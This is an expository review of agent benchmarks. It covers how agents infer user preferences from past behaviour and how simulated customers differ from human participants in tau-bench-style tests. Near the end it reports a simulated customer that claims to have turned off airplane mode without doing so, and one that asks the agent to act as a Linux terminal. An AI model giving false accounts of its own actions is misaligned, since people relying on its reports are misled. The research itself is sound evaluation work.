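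Some tasks require the agent to ask the user a question. In one, a user who drinks strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee for a meeting on the 26th. The agent has to remember this preference, notice that the meeting time is missing, and ask for it. Anthropic's Claude models completed 27.4% of such tasks on average, compared with 46.0% of tasks overall.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of all tasks with the full history, 45.4% with the summary and 43.0% with the search tool. With the full history, it completed 33.7% of tasks in all four attempts. Some weaker models did better with the summary than with the full history. For example, o4-mini scored 27.0% with the summary and 21.0% with the full history, perhaps because it performs less well with very long prompts.

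### Preferences shown only in recorded web sessions

VitaBench's users sometimes state their preferences outright. In one sample history, a user asks the assistant to "prioritize watermelon flavor for fruit tea in the future", so the agent only has to remember the instruction. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) leaves out such statements and gives its agents only recordings of earlier browsing on copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and a map site.

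To make each recording, the team gave an agent a task together with a preference, such as finding the travel time between two universities for someone who prefers to drive. They then removed the instruction and kept the recording, in which the agent selects the car option. They did this for ten invented users with twelve preferences each, which produced 120 recordings averaging about ten steps.

The test tasks don't state the preferences they depend on. The same user might ask how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, and the agent has to give the driving time. A program compares the agent's answer, or the contents of the page it leaves open, with a reference. Half of the 480 tasks depend on one preference and half on two, such as how the user travels and where they live.

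A search tool picked the two recordings that best matched the request, a small model (GPT-5-nano) described the preference it inferred from the screenshots, and the agent used that description to carry out the task. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models tested, completing 15.6% of tasks with history and 7.7% without it. With history, it completed 22.9% of the tasks that involved one preference and 8.3% of those that involved two.

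The improvement is small, but it comes from the user's own history. When Shin and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro recordings of another user with conflicting preferences, its score fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history.

Most of the losses occurred after the search. The search tool found the right recording for 71.9% of tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fitted the user's preference in only 27.7%. The weak point also varied with the type of preference:

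- **Cart or wishlist.** The search found the right recording only 5% of the time, because the pages look almost the same whichever the user chooses.
- **Product filters.** The search found the right recording 75% of the time, but the agents' behaviour fitted the preference in only 3.3% of cases. A common error was to sort the products when the user's habit was to filter them.
- **Phone model.** The search always found the right recording, and behaviour fitted the preference in 70% of cases.

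People did much better at recognising the preferences. Two annotators outside the project looked at 60 of the recordings and identified the preference 85.8% of the time on average. The recordings therefore usually contain enough information to identify the preference, at least for someone who knows there is one to find.

### Preferences about how the agent behaves

An agent can order the right dessert and still annoy the user, for example by asking for confirmation three times. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, which tests whether agents learn how a person wants to be helped. It covers 14 attributes of an agent's behaviour, each with two or three settings. For autonomy, the settings are:

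- **Reactive.** The agent looks things up freely but asks before it drafts anything, changes a record or contacts anyone.
- **Self-directed.** The agent also drafts and makes routine changes by itself, but asks before important changes and before it contacts anyone.
- **Autonomous.** The agent does all of this without asking and reports afterwards.

Other attributes include reply length, whether the agent explains its reasoning, whether it contacts the user unprompted, and whether it asks for missing details one at a time, all at once or not at all.

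A person may want different settings at work and at home, and may change their mind. The benchmark therefore represents a preference as a state, p(u, c, a, t), which is the correct setting for user u in context c (work or personal) on attribute a at time t. With 14 attributes and two contexts, each user has 28 settings at any time.

The agent spends 99 sessions with each of four simulated users over four simulated months. The users never name a setting. They react to what the agent does, so each agent's history depends on its own behaviour, unlike the ready-made histories in AdaptArena. In five of the sessions, a scripted event changes one of the user's preferences. For example, after an agent sends a message too early, the user may start to require confirmation.

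Li, Chen and colleagues divide the agent's job into three stages:

1. **Acquire.** After each exchange, the memory system updates its store, M(t+1) = A(M(t), x(t), y(t)), where x is the user's message and y is what the agent said and did.
2. **Select.** When a new message arrives, the system retrieves evidence, E(t) = R(M(t), x(t)), and the agent chooses a setting.
3. **Realise.** The agent's reply and actions have to follow the correct setting.

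The second stage is easy to score because the agent has to declare its choice by calling a tool. At the end, the agent goes through 28 short test sessions per user, one for each setting. Selection accuracy is the share of sessions in which it chooses correctly. Two stricter measures give credit only when both choices in a pair are correct. Context sensitivity pairs the choices at work and at home where the right settings differ, and change tracking pairs the choices before and after a change. For the third stage, a language model rates the agent's behaviour from 1 to 5 without seeing which setting it chose.

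Random choices would be correct 45.2% of the time. Agents with no memory averaged 49.6% across four models. Three memory systems that search for relevant records scored only slightly higher, between 49.9% and 50.0%. Agents that kept notes in a single file and read all of it scored 59.2%.

In one case, the agent sent a user an unprompted reminder at work, and the user objected. All four memory systems stored the objection. In a later test session, only the agent with the notes file saw it and correctly chose to stay quiet. The search systems returned the earlier reminder or other events from the user's work, and the agents using them chose to contact the user again. As in HorizonBench, the relevant remark didn't resemble the new request, so a search for similar text missed it. The retrieved text contained a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled test sessions with the search systems.

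The notes file improved change tracking from 11.2% to 25.4%, but context sensitivity was 14.4%, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. This drop is uncertain because only 18 pairs of settings differed between work and home, but one example shows how a note can lose its context. In a personal session, a user asked the agent to handle one topic at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, so most of the agents also did it at work, where the user wanted all the topics organised in one reply.

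### Agents that are told the preference

All three teams also gave agents the relevant preferences directly. Agents then didn't have to infer or remember them, so any remaining failures must come from applying the preferences, from carrying out the task, or from the scoring.

| Benchmark and measure | No history | From history | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench 2.0: tasks completed, average of Claude models | Not reported | 46.0% | 51.2% |
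| AdaptArena: tasks completed, Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 82.9% |
| MemPABench: correct setting chosen, average of four models | 49.6% | 59.2% (notes file) | 99.0% |

In AdaptArena, the main difficulty was working out the user's preference. When Shin and colleagues gave agents all twelve of a user's preferences and had them pick the relevant one, Gemini 3 Pro completed 68.3% of tasks. Its losses when working from recordings can therefore be divided into roughly 17 percentage points from failures that remained when it knew the relevant preference, 15 from having to pick that preference out of twelve, and 53 from having to use the recordings.

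The 53 points reflect the method as well as the models. Every agent relied on the same small model to describe the preference, and that model was given each recording only up to the step that best matched the request. If the user chose the car option after that step, the choice was missing from the model's input. A stronger model given the whole recording might do much better.

The team argues that execution is also a major bottleneck, because Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in only 47.4% of the tasks where its behaviour fitted the preference, but it completed 82.9% of tasks when told the preference. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of tasks, but the gap suggests that vague or partly wrong descriptions may have caused some of the failures that look like poor execution.

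In VitaBench, by contrast, telling agents the user's true preferences raised average scores by only about five points for the Claude models and about nine for the DeepSeek models (from 44.1% to 52.7%). Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed two DeepSeek models' transcripts from the ordinary runs, where agents weren't told these preferences. It classified most of the errors as preference errors, such as choosing a popular item over one that suited the user. Together, these results suggest that agents often fail to use a preference even when they have it.

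The strict scoring probably also contributes to the failures. If an agent met each of seven conditions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all seven 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time. The shops also include many items that are wrong in just one respect. The paper gives no human score for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures come from the agents and how many from faults in the tasks or the scoring.

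In MemPABench, agents that were told the correct setting almost always selected it, so their errors in the ordinary test came mainly from memory. But they didn't always follow the setting they selected. For five settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of correct selections led to behaviour that the judge rated 4 or higher, compared with 95% for the other settings. One agent chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day" with three reasons. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to the models' tendencies, such as saying too much and guessing missing facts instead of asking.

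A better memory system could help an agent considerably with the preferences in MemPABench, but the VitaBench control suggests that even an agent with perfect knowledge of the user would leave about half of VitaBench's tasks unfinished.

### What past behaviour can show about a preference

All three benchmarks are meant to be realistic, and in some ways they are. VitaBench's users browse far more than they buy, and MemPABench's users react to what the agent has done. But in all three, the designers chose the preference first and then produced behaviour to express it. An agent serving a real user has only the behaviour and must decide whether it expresses a preference at all.

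Purchases are as ambiguous as the traveller's flights after nine, since they can reflect price, stock or habit as well as preference. If the Jinzhou user had always ordered from highly rated shops, it could be because she insists on them or because there are few others nearby. In the second case, she might have been happy with the cheaper soup from Guangfu. In VitaBench, the profile removes this ambiguity.

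The noise in VitaBench's histories addresses part of this problem, because an agent has to disregard events such as an order placed for a friend. However, the designers also decided which events count as noise. They told the model that wrote the histories not to invent preferences beyond those supplied, so the histories are probably tidier than real ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that constructed histories may miss some of the diversity of real behaviour.

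AdaptArena relies on even less evidence, because it establishes each preference from a single session. A person who looks up a cycling route once may cycle everywhere, or their car may not have started that day. In another task, a user asks the agent to "save" a balm, and the agent has to put it in the shopping cart because that is where the user saves things according to their profile, though most people would probably expect it on a wishlist. The annotators' 85.8% doesn't show how often one session of a real person's browsing would be enough to infer a preference.

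MemPABench's users are based on characters from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. A language model extracted the characters' preferences from transcripts, and the researchers checked them against the scenes and filled in the settings that had no usable evidence. They changed the names so that agents couldn't rely on knowing the shows. Basing users on television characters makes them consistent and distinctive, but it assumes that people want the same treatment from software as from colleagues and friends. With only four users, the averages may not hold for a wider population.

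A more realistic test could record what else was available when the person made each choice, including prices and stock, and ask them afterwards why they chose as they did. It could also give credit for recognising that the evidence is too weak to infer a preference. For example, an agent might decide that one car journey is insufficient evidence and give the times for driving, cycling and public transport. That would be useful to most people, but the agent wouldn't have identified the preference that AdaptArena tests.

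## Replacing the simulated customer with people

A language model played the user in most of the conversations described so far. Two research teams instead gave τ-bench's tasks to people and kept the databases, the company's policy and the final-state reward the same. If the same agent succeeds less often with people than with a simulated user, the change of user is probably the reason.

In both studies, participants played the role of a customer. For example, a participant reads that they own a skateboard and want to exchange it for a shorter bamboo one, then tries to get the agent to make the exchange. They don't actually own a skateboard, so nothing happens to them if the agent sends the wrong one. The experiments compare simulated users with people acting out an assigned scenario, who may behave differently from customers with a problem of their own.

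### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then grouped the tasks into six levels by success rate, from 0% to 100%, and drew three tasks from each level, 18 in all.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in eight groups of about 40 and one of 22. Each participant did two tasks from the harder half and two from the easier half, with GPT-4o as the agent. The team removed names and personality descriptions from the task instructions. They told participants not to invent facts, but otherwise to talk as they normally would.

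Some of the scripts are hard to follow. In one, the customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on their card. They want to split the payment. If they can't, they want to find out which item is the most expensive and cancel only that one. If that isn't possible either, they want to switch every item to its cheapest version, provided this brings the total down to $1,131, and otherwise cancel the order. A person playing this customer has to keep going back to the script, while a language model has it in its prompt at every turn.

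With participants in the US, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. With simulated users it had succeeded in 50% of runs on the same 18 tasks, because the team had picked equal numbers from levels running evenly from 0% to 100%. The averages are close, but they hide larger differences at individual levels. To measure these, the team adapted a statistic that researchers use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

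calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people on tasks at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Differences in opposite directions don't cancel out, so the calibration error is zero only if the two rates match at every level.

For US participants, the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people averaged 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. If each of the six levels of simulated success had the same number of conversations, these two gaps contribute 8.6 of the 15.1 points, more than half, and the gaps at the other four levels average 9.7 points. The published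 averages are consistent only if, at each of those four levels, the agent succeeded less often with people than with simulated users, or about equally often.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested whether the agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models in that role, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's average success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the simulated customer could therefore raise the agent's measured success rate by nearly 9 points. Part of the increase may come from τ-bench's tasks appearing in the newer models' training data, which the team could not rule out.

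To see why conversations failed, they read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the human ones. Conversations with people therefore usually failed because the person misunderstood the script, was ambiguous or carried out only part of it.

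Real customers also forget things and express themselves badly, and an agent should be able to cope. But a participant can also depart from the script. If the script specifies a red suitcase and the participant asks for a blue one, an agent that sends the blue one fails, even though a real customer who asks for a blue suitcase usually wants one. Some of the difference between people and simulated users therefore reflects how carefully people follow a script, and the 45 conversations don't show how much.

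### Dialect, age and country

The US participants were either White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) or Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. All participants outside the US were between 18 and 34.

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
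| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two US groups is unlikely to be chance. After the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, SAE speakers' odds of success were about 1.8 times those of AAVE speakers (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the odds were about 3.5 times as high for SAE speakers, although that estimate relies on only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

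The cause is less certain. The team recruited White SAE speakers and Black AAVE speakers and left out people who mixed the two dialects, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Their messages were similar on the surface. SAE speakers wrote 12.6 words per turn and AAVE speakers 12.4, and polite expressions appeared in 19.1% and 19.7% of their turns, respectively.

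The largest difference was in how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right lamp for the wrong model. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with SAE speakers. The agent may have misunderstood AAVE speakers' phrasing, or more of them may have departed from the script, but the team's analysis of who was at fault doesn't separate the two groups. Either way, a test with one simulated customer would not have shown that the agent served AAVE speakers so much worse.

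As a remedy, Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a name and a city, for example Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. The team saw no obvious cultural references or stereotyped language in the resulting conversations, so it isn't clear what the added details changed.

### How much of the gap would appear anyway

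The calibration error in this study has a statistical problem because the same five simulated runs sort the tasks into levels and supply the success rates that the team compares with those from people. Suppose the agent has a true success rate of 20% on some task. It will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which puts the task in the 0% level. If people behaved exactly like the simulated user, the agent would succeed with 20% of them, and the simulated user would appear to have underestimated the agent by 20 points.

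The size of this effect depends on how the tasks' true success rates are spread. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), a task with c successes in five runs has an expected success rate on any further run of

(c + 1) / 7.

A task that failed all five runs has an expected success rate of 1/7, or 14.3%, on a rerun with the same simulated user. For a task that succeeded three times, the expected rate is 4/7, or 57.1%. A rerun would therefore have accounted for nearly half of the rise from 0% to 30.8% when people replaced the simulated user on the hardest tasks. On the tasks at 60%, it would have accounted for only about 3 points of the 21-point drop to 39.0%, so most of that drop needs another explanation.

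The same calculation gives a baseline for the calibration error. The expected rates differ from the recorded ones by an average of 8.6 points across the six levels. Having only three tasks at each level adds variation that raises this to about 11 points, which is the calibration error expected from people who behaved exactly like the simulated user. The error for SAE speakers, 11.7 points, is close to this baseline, but the 20.3 points for AAVE speakers is far above it.

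The uniform prior is only an assumption. If the agent almost always solves many of the tasks and almost never solves others, as its repeated attempts in the original τ-bench experiments suggest, five runs estimate its success rate on each task more accurately and the baseline is lower. The team could avoid the problem by using one set of runs to sort the tasks and a second set to compare with the results from people.

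It also affects their politeness experiment. Polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of the simulated user's turns but 19.9% of people's, so the team told the simulated user to use them at most once or twice per conversation. In the new runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which the team interprets as sensitivity to the prompt. Under a uniform prior, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even if the team had repeated the runs with the old prompt.

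The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. The human results stayed the same, so these changes come entirely from new simulated runs and a new grouping of the tasks. They are weak evidence that a less polite simulated user represents anybody better.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

In a second experiment, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 451 US residents played the customers in the benchmark's full set of 165 retail and airline tasks, with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. The term "Sim2Real gap" comes from robotics, where machines trained in simulation often fail in the physical world.

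The same agent then served 31 simulated users. Eighteen were proprietary models, nine were open models and four were trained specifically to imitate people or play characters.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated the customer, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, remain cooperative when the agent makes mistakes and don't get properly annoyed. The 14-point gap is for the most favourable simulated user, so a typical one inflates the score by less.

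The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised models than with people. The team attributes this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions and doesn't regard it as a sign of realism. That may be right, but failure to follow the script could also explain some of the lower success with people, especially since Seshadri and colleagues found that most of the human failures they read were due to the participant.

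Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by using GPT-5 to screen each conversation and survey. They kept only those it classified as showing that the participant had played the part with reasonable effort and answered responsibly. To check the screening, one of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand and found 11 unacceptable. GPT-5 had accepted 2 of those 11 and rejected 6 of the 40 acceptable ones.

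The remaining participants mostly followed their scripts, so careless acting is less likely to explain the 63.6%. However, the filter may also have removed people who were just confused or brief, and an agent has to serve such customers too. If so, the 63.6% overstates how well the agent would do with an unselected group.

### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely each simulated user resembled people, Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customer's messages under four headings: style, the pattern of giving information, clarification, and reaction to errors. Style includes the length of messages and the share that contain a polite expression. For each feature, they compared the model's average M with the human average H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

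Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the averages are equal. GPT-4o, for example, used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns and people did in 15.3% of theirs, which gives

100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6.

Other features differed more. People wrote fewer than three words in 29.0% of their turns, but GPT-4o did so in 1.0%, for a Dice score of only 6.7. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, compared with 7.3% for people, and proposed a different approach in 19.1%, compared with 8.4%.

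In one retail task, a customer returning an air purifier has to identify himself. The human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and finished the task in eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

The average of the Dice scores under each heading gives four numbers, D1 to D4. The User-Sim Index combines them with the calibration error and with a comparison of survey answers:

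index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + Eval] / 6

In this formula the calibration error is a fraction, so 12 points becomes 0.12. Eval is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's), with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the index is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

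The three batches of human participants also differed from one another. Comparing them gives an index of 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey answers | Calibration error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
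| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models.

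The index combines how much a simulated customer sounds like a person with how closely the agent's success rates with it match those with people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded very little like a person, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human ones as one batch of people was to another. GPT-5.1 sounded more like a person but had twice the calibration error. For estimating only how often an agent will succeed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been the better stand-in, even though its index was 13 points lower. This comparison is tentative because an earlier version of the paper reported quite different calibration errors for some models, including 21.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.1 for GPT-5.1.

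The Dice scores depend only on the ratio of the two averages, so a model that does something in 0.5% of turns when people do it in 1% gets the same 66.7 as a model at 40% when people are at 80%. Rare features can therefore greatly lower a heading's score. Some of the features are also crude, such as the share of turns that contain a dash, which is used to measure formality.

Comparing averages also reveals little about how customers differ from one another. If half of all customers wrote three words at a time and the other half wrote thirty, a simulated user that always wrote about sixteen would nearly match the average message length but write like none of them. The team measures how much message length varies within a conversation, which is different from variation between customers.

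To build more varied simulated customers, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses the 495 human conversations as its standard of human behaviour.

### When people and the reward disagree

After each conversation, participants in the second experiment said whether the agent had completed their task. They could answer that it had failed, partially succeeded, succeeded or exceeded expectations. A fifth option was that company policy had prevented success and the agent had clearly explained this. The team compared the answers with τ-bench's final-state reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

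Participants' judgments of success had little to do with the reward. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 (failures) to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 (passes) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore slightly more likely to report success after a failure (70.6%) than after a pass (67%). With a 63.6% pass rate across 495 conversations, participants disagreed with the reward on about 127 of the 180 failures and 104 of the 315 passes.

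The disagreement between people's reports and the reward doesn't show in the averages, which are close. People reported success in about 68% of conversations, and the reward recorded it in 64%.

Some of the dissatisfaction with passes arises when both the customer's answer and the reward are correct. An agent that correctly refuses a request earns a pass, but the customer can truthfully answer that the task wasn't completed. Of the conversations in which participants blamed policy, 81% had a reward of 1. The 33% may include many of these correct refusals. If so, it overstates how often bad work earns a pass.

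The 127 failures that people considered successes are harder to explain, and several causes probably contribute:

- **The task or the check is faulty.** An earlier audit judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks to be faulty. With three conversations per task, they could account for at most 75 of the 127, although some retail tasks may have faults too.
- **The participant departed from the script.** Someone who accepts a cheaper skateboard than the script calls for can leave satisfied, while the database no longer matches the recorded answer.
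- **The agent made a mistake that the participant didn't see.** If the agent reports a refund to PayPal and actually sends it to a credit card, the conversation looks successful. The interface did show some of the agent's tool use, but a participant would have had to read it closely.
- **The missing information didn't matter to the participant.** Few people would complain about a rounded figure, even though it can cost the agent the reward.

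Only the first and last are faults of the reward. In the second, the result depends on whether the script or the person playing it decides what the customer wanted. In the third, the reward is right and the participant is wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe the reward as "orthogonal" to the quality people perceive, meaning that one barely predicts the other. This describes their data accurately, but it doesn't establish which is the better measure of whether the customer was served.

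Someone playing a role may not be able to judge success. Participants report in the survey whether their goal was achieved, but the goal belongs to a character. Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer who is in debt, cares which of two options saves her more money, but the person playing her is no better or worse off whichever the agent chooses. Unlike a participant, a real customer also finds out later whether the right parcel arrives and the refund appears, and may then revise a favourable opinion formed at the end of the chat.

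However, participants know some things that a comparison of databases can't detect, such as whether the agent understood them the first time, whether it asked for the same order number twice and whether they would use it again. They can also recognise an acceptable solution that the task's author didn't think of. Their answers about effort and pace are more credible than their verdicts on whether the character got what they wanted, because participants experienced the effort and pace themselves.

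Even in those ratings, efficiency, smoothness and the overall score were distributed almost identically for passes and failures. That isn't surprising for efficiency and smoothness, since the reward wasn't designed to measure whether a conversation flows well. But participants would presumably have given a lower overall score if they had noticed the agent changing the wrong order. Either they often didn't notice, or the reward often recorded a failure when there was no mistake to notice.

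Someone with the script, the conversation and the final database could sort the roughly 230 disagreements into these categories to show how much of the problem lies with the reward. Until someone does this, we can't treat the 70.6% as the share of failures that were really successes.

Asking a simulated user for its opinion doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as people, it rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

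### The direction of the bias

Zhou and colleagues find that simulated users make agents look better than they are, while Seshadri and colleagues find that they do so on moderately difficult tasks but make agents look worse on the hardest. These findings differ less than they seem to, because in both studies the agent's average success rate was lower with people than with simulated users (or with most of them, in the larger study). In the smaller study, the published figures imply that the agent succeeded more often with US participants than with simulated users only at the 0% level.

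At that level, the agent's recorded success with simulated users was zero. That figure could not be too high, and a single success with a person makes it an underestimate. The larger study included every task in the benchmark, so its overall success rates don't have this problem.

About 16 of the 30.8 points on the hardest tasks remain after allowing for the change expected on a rerun. A simulated user that misreads an unclear instruction may misread it the same way in all five runs, while people read it in several ways and some get it right. The level also has only three tasks, so if people nearly always succeeded at one and never at the other two, the average would be about 31%.

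The size of the bias depends on who the people are. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, about the same as the 50% with simulated users, but with speakers of African American Vernacular English its success rate was more than 10 points lower. Zhou and colleagues report a single success rate for a sample that was 66% White and 12% Black, and a different mix might have produced a different gap.

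The gap between scores with simulated and real users depends as much on the model playing the customer as on the people it is supposed to represent. In the smaller study, replacing one Claude model with another in that role changed the agent's score by 9 points, while scores with simulated users and US participants differed by about 5 points. A company therefore can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a standard amount.

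The gap might matter little to someone choosing between two agents if both did worse by the same amount when people replaced the simulated users. Neither experiment can show whether this happens, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also tested a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five of their simulated users, and the index ranked those simulated users in nearly the same order. This shows that the index is fairly stable, but without human conversations with the second agent, it doesn't show whether tests with people and tests with simulated users would favor the same agent.

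## How simulated users fail and how they are checked

Comparing simulated users with people takes hundreds of participants and doesn't by itself identify which behaviour distorts the score. A cheaper check is to read the simulated user's side of each conversation and look for places where it departs from the task instruction. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) did this for 375 retail, airline, telecom and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. Seven models played the customer in turn, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent.

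For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the hidden instruction into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a phone number. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion that applied:

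UFS = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if the customer in conversation i met criterion j, and 0 otherwise. One lapse therefore counts as much as five.

| Customer played by | Agent's average reward | UFS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
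| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The same agent's average reward varied by 15 points depending on the simulated customer. With the six customers other than GPT-5.4 mini, the average rewards were within 8 points of each other, and some of that difference is probably chance because each customer attempted each task only once.

In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, the simulated customer had broken at least one criterion. However, a customer's fidelity does not predict the agent's reward well. The agent scored 13.5 points higher when Qwen3.6-35B played the customer than when GPT-5.4 mini did, although the two were about equally unfaithful. The difference depends on what kind of mistakes the customer makes.

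### Which faults raise or lower the score

The most common fault was premature disclosure, which means giving information before the agent has asked for it or the instruction allows it. It occurred 480 times. In one telecom conversation, Qwen3.6-35B opened by giving a name and phone number, although it had been instructed to wait for the agent to ask. Premature disclosure had no consistent effect on the agent's pass rate, though it should make the agent's job easier. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without the fault, for the same customer model and type of task. The pass rate was 4.3 points lower with the fault on average, but the median difference was 3.3 points higher.

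When the customer disclosed too much, GPT-5.5 made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions in the conversations it passed. It would presumably have asked for the name and number anyway, so getting them early saved it work without changing the result.

Real callers often introduce themselves without being asked, so a simulated customer who discloses information too early can break the benchmark's instruction and still behave realistically. Jain and Sandhu say UFS measures whether the customer followed the instruction, not how realistic the customer was.

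Drifting from the goal was much rarer, with 134 cases, but the agent's pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower when it happened. This category includes giving up, stopping too soon and accepting an outcome the instruction rules out. Difficult tasks may cause both drifting and failure, so drifting may not explain the whole difference.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) gives examples of simulated users drifting from their instructions. One simulated passenger asked for four bags when the instruction said three, and kept supplying the wrong booking number. A simulated customer never mentioned the shopping task and instead asked the agent to behave like a Linux terminal, then to write a biography of a figure skater. The agent sensibly refused but scored zero.

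The score also drops if the simulated user ends the conversation before the agent has finished the task. In one retail conversation, the agent asked for permission to exchange a speaker. The simulated customer said yes and sent the stop marker in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the exchange.

Other simulated users keep talking for too long. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People took 4.31 turns on average. Models that were only prompted to play a user took between 6.45 and 8.62 turns unless the prompt limited the length, while a model trained on such conversations without further controls took 3.55. Extra turns can lower the agent's score if the conversation reaches its maximum length.

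A simulated customer can also claim to have done something it hasn't. In one telecom conversation, Gemma 4 26B, playing the customer, said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function that does so, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. This should normally lower the agent's score, because the telecom checks depend on the state of the phone, but the agent passed that task anyway.

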